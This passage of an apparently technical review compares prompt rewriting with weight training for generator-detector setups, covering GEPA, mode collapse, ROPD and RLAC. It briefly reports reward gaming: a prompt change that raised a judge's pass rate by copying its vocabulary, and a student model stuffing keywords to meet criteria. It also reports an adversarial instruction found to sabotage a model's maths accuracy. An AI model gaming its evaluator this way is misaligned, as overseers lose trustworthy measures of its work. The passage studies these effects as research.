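Prompt rewriting leaves the model's abilities intact, and restoring the previous prompt undoes any damage. Restoring a saved checkpoint also undoes damage to the weights, so the practical advantage is smaller than it sounds. People can read a prompt, unlike weights, but Wahi points out that its effect on behaviour may still surprise them.

Fixed weights don't guarantee varied output. The best response to a fixed detector is to produce only its top-scoring text. This argument concerns only the probabilities of the texts, so it applies however the generator is controlled, and a short instruction can specify almost exactly that text. Prompt rewriting also lacks a KL penalty, and a limit on the prompt's length is a poor substitute because it gives no useful bound on how far the output distribution can move. Wahi compares this with choosing the best of n sampled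 outputs, which moves the distribution by a KL divergence of at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.2 for eight samples.

In an extreme example, Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find an instruction that would lower GPT-5 Mini's score on 30 competition problems without contradicting the task. The resulting instruction added a few irrelevant facts to the prompt, and accuracy fell from 76% to 10%. Although the weights never changed, most responses ended with the same string, the placeholder from the formatting instructions, instead of an answer.

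Prompted models also tend to lack variety from the start. For *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) collected about 1.1 million poems from 16 open-weight models, covering 15 poetic forms and 248 topics. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems, and the smallest Ministral model used it in 65%. Poems from the Ministral family opened with the same three words 16.8% of the time. The 70,680 prompts, written by language models, were all different, so varied prompts did not by themselves produce varied poems.

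The models' poems relied on a few words much more than human poems did. The most frequent 1% of content words accounted for 46% to 62% of word occurrences, depending on the model, compared with 25% in a collection of 1,442 human poems. Sample size probably explains part of this gap, because a larger collection contains more distinct words, so its top 1% includes more words and covers more of the text. The models' vocabularies included many rarer words and rhymes, which suggests a better prompt could bring out more variety.

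It is unclear how much more, though. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) compared base models, which are trained only to predict text, with versions later trained to follow instructions. Each model wrote many stories, and a judge labelled features such as location and genre. The paper measured variety by the entropy of these labels. For example, location entropy is 1 bit if half the stories are set in a forest and half in a city, but 0.47 bits if the split is 90–10.

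Larger base models wrote more varied stories, but larger instruction-trained models mostly wrote less varied ones. Asking a model to brainstorm first, or to write several different stories in one response, increased variety without closing the gap. A change to training, which isn't available to users who can change only the prompt, closed about 85% of the gap on the story test for a model with 2.5 billion parameters. The researchers attached descriptions of content to the training texts and prevented the later training from changing how the model chose among such descriptions.

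Output can also collapse within a single text. In *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation*, Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2026) studied long continuations in which a model gradually loses variety or repeats one sentence indefinitely. At a temperature of 0.7, ordinary sampling avoided collapse only 8% of the time. Weakening the most persistent patterns in the model's stored internal state raised this to 56%, but the method requires access to that state. The problem is probably less serious for short texts such as news items.

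If a generator's output has little variety to begin with, prompt-level training could look more stable than it is, because there is less variety to lose. An experimenter would therefore have to compare the output with the reference text as well as with the generator's earlier output.

### Keeping a pool of prompts

The search for a prompt can narrow too, because an optimiser that always rewrites its best prompt so far may use all its remaining rollouts to refine one idea. GEPA avoids this by keeping any prompt that gets the top score on at least one validation example, unless another prompt is at least as good on every example and better on some.

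Suppose three prompts have these results, where 1 means a correct answer:

| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Prompt B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Prompt C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |

An optimiser that uses only average scores would always rewrite prompt A. GEPA drops prompt C, because A matches or beats it on every example, but keeps B, the only prompt that solves example 3. It then picks A for rewriting two thirds of the time and B one third, in proportion to the number of examples on which each has the top score.

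With Qwen3 8B on four tasks, this raised the average score by 12.4 points over the original prompts. Always rewriting the best prompt gained 6.1 points, and keeping the four prompts with the highest average scores gained 5.1, so a pool helps only if its prompts are good at different things. On IFBench, always rewriting the best prompt ended at 30.4%, below the original prompt's 36.9%. SALF adopts every rewrite, so it has even less protection against such a drop.

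GEPA keeps a pool of prompts but returns only the one with the best average score, so the pool can make the output more varied only if the system generates text with several of its prompts. In an adversarial game, the pool could also be used for replay, since prompts take little space to store and running an old one would give the detector fresh examples of an old fault. This is conjecture, as is the idea that a written list of past tricks would keep a detector from forgetting them.

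### Settings without a learning rate

Prompt-level training is still sensitive to hyperparameters. Instead of numerical settings such as a learning rate, developers have to choose which models write, criticise and judge, how to word their instructions, how many rewrites to try and when to stop, and these choices can matter as much. Agrawal and colleagues added a step to GEPA that combines parts of two successful candidates. With GPT-4.1 Mini, this increased the average gain over the original prompts from 12.2 to 13.3 points. With Qwen3 8B, the same settings reduced the gain from 9.6 to 7.2 points, and the IFBench score fell from 38.6% to 28.2%. They attribute this to settings that didn't suit Qwen, such as when to start combining candidates.

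With a fixed judge, there is also a risk that prompt changes will raise the pass rate without improving the output. Wahi describes a prompt change in a production system that raised a judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, but made the system no more precise at identifying defects. A detector that kept learning might come to ignore such vocabulary, but SALF never updates its judge.

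Systems that train prompts and weights together need settings for both. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) alternates six steps of reinforcement learning with a round of GEPA. It needs a learning rate and warm-up for the weights, and a pool size and other GEPA settings that differ between domains. For one dataset, it also drops GRPO's division by the standard deviation and doubles the batch size.

Testing sensitivity to these choices is expensive. Melcer and colleagues used about 5.7 billion tokens, which would cost roughly $42,500 at list prices, on one model and three sets of problems. They still found high variance between runs, and warned that other models, starting prompts or rewriting instructions might give different results.

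### Written feedback for a generator that trains its weights

A detector can give its feedback in words while the generator's weights still train, which makes it possible to study written feedback separately from prompt rewriting. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, replace GAD's trained detector with written criteria. Their method, ROPD, has four steps:

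1. Collect four responses from the teacher, GPT-5.2, and eight from the student.
2. Have GPT-5.2 compare them and write 4 to 12 yes-or-no criteria, each with a weight from 1 to 5. It favours merits that the teacher's responses have and the student's lack.
3. Have GPT-5.2 check each student response against the criteria, without showing it the teacher's responses.
4. Divide the weight of the criteria that a response meets by the total weight, and use the result as the reward for GRPO.

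In one example, the criteria had a total weight of 22. A partly correct solution met criteria with a combined weight of 17 and scored 0.77, while an invented derivation met one criterion with a weight of 5 and scored 0.23. A judge that gave a single overall score rated them 0.70 and 0.55. The wider gap makes the ranking less vulnerable to small errors, though it doesn't by itself strengthen a GRPO update, which divides by the spread of the scores.

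The student was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that answered without extended reasoning. The table shows its accuracy, in per cent, on four maths competitions:

| Source of reward | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT, February 2025 | HMMT, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.2 | 20.8 | 10.4 | 7.1 |
| GAD's trained detector | 27.5 | 23.3 | 12.8 | 14.1 |
| One overall score from GPT-5.2 | 62.5 | 56.6 | 28.9 | 38.8 |
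| Written criteria (ROPD) | 65.0 | 58.8 | 31.7 | 41.7 |

The third row shows that little of ROPD's lead over GAD on AIME 2024 comes from the criteria. ROPD beat GAD by 37.5 points, but training on an overall score from the same teacher, without criteria, already beat GAD by 35. GPT-5.2 can judge whether a solution is right, whereas GAD's detector learns only to distinguish the teacher's responses from the student's. The judge's ability to check maths therefore probably mattered far more than the form of its feedback. The criteria did add something, since ROPD also beat the overall score on the three other competitions and on tests of science, medicine and instruction following.

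Accuracy on AIME 2024 also depended on what the criteria were based on. It was 60.8% with criteria based on the question alone, 61.4% with the question and the teacher's responses, and 62.3% with the question and the student's responses. Only criteria drawn from both sets of responses beat the overall score, and with one teacher response instead of four, accuracy fell to 47.1%. The student sometimes met the criteria without being right, for example by stuffing in keywords, but Hong and colleagues report this in fewer than 2% of responses, mostly early in training.

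They suggest that GAD did badly because the student started so far behind the teacher that the detector saturated. This is plausible, but another of their results fits it less well. When the student could reason at length, it started at 70.4% on AIME 2024, much closer to the teacher's 80.8%, yet GAD still added only 0.2 points, while ROPD added 5.0. GAD may also have had too little training. The shared settings allowed one pass over the data, while the original GAD experiments used two adversarial passes after a warm-up.

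ROPD avoids several problems of adversarial co-training because it trains only the student. The criteria change as the student changes, but GPT-5.2's weights stay fixed, so it can't overfit to the student's latest responses or forget earlier faults. ROPD's success is therefore weak evidence about how well training two models together would work if one of them communicated in words.

*RLAC* (2025) trains the weights of two models, a generator and a critic, on pairs of better and worse outputs. The critic identifies one likely fault in a response, such as a false statement in a biography or an input that would break a program. An outside checker then decides whether the fault is real. The critic gets the reward if it is, and the generator gets it if not. When an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with RLAC wrote eight-sentence biographies, 88.9% of the facts were correct, compared with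 86.7% for a method that checks every fact. RLAC needed 77,000 checks, while the other method needed 439,000.

The paper also tested a frozen critic and a checker that gave random verdicts. These results are for eight-sentence biographies by a 4-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Correct facts per biography | Wrong facts per biography | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
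| RLAC | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |
| RLAC with a frozen critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| RLAC with random verdicts | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |

With the frozen critic, a slightly higher share of the generator's facts were correct, but only because the generator wrote fewer facts, both correct and incorrect. On programming tasks, the share of the frozen critic's test cases that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% in three rounds, and its later test cases were mostly small variations on earlier ones. The share stayed above 39% for a critic that kept training. On one programming test, the generator's final score was 93.3% with the critic that kept training and 92.1% with the frozen one, a difference of only two problems out of 164.

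The frozen critic had a fixed prompt as well as fixed weights, so RLAC shows the value of an adaptive critic but not whether rewriting the critic's prompt would have been enough. Random verdicts removed the benefit of training the weights, whereas Melcer and colleagues' wrong answers seldom harmed prompt rewriting. The tasks and models differ, but if the contrast holds more generally, prompt rewriting tolerates bad feedback partly because it learns little from the details of any feedback. It might then gain little from a detector's more precise judgements.

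### The missing comparison

None of the works cited here compares prompt rewriting with weight updates for training a generator and a detector against each other on the same task. GEPA's comparison with GRPO comes closest, but its scorers are fixed. A direct test could start both methods from the same open-weight models and give them the same reference text, number of generated texts and tuning effort. Each method would also need a run with a frozen detector, to separate the effect of training against a changing detector from that of ordinary optimisation. The test would have to run well beyond two or three rounds, because cycling and gradual loss of variety may not appear sooner.
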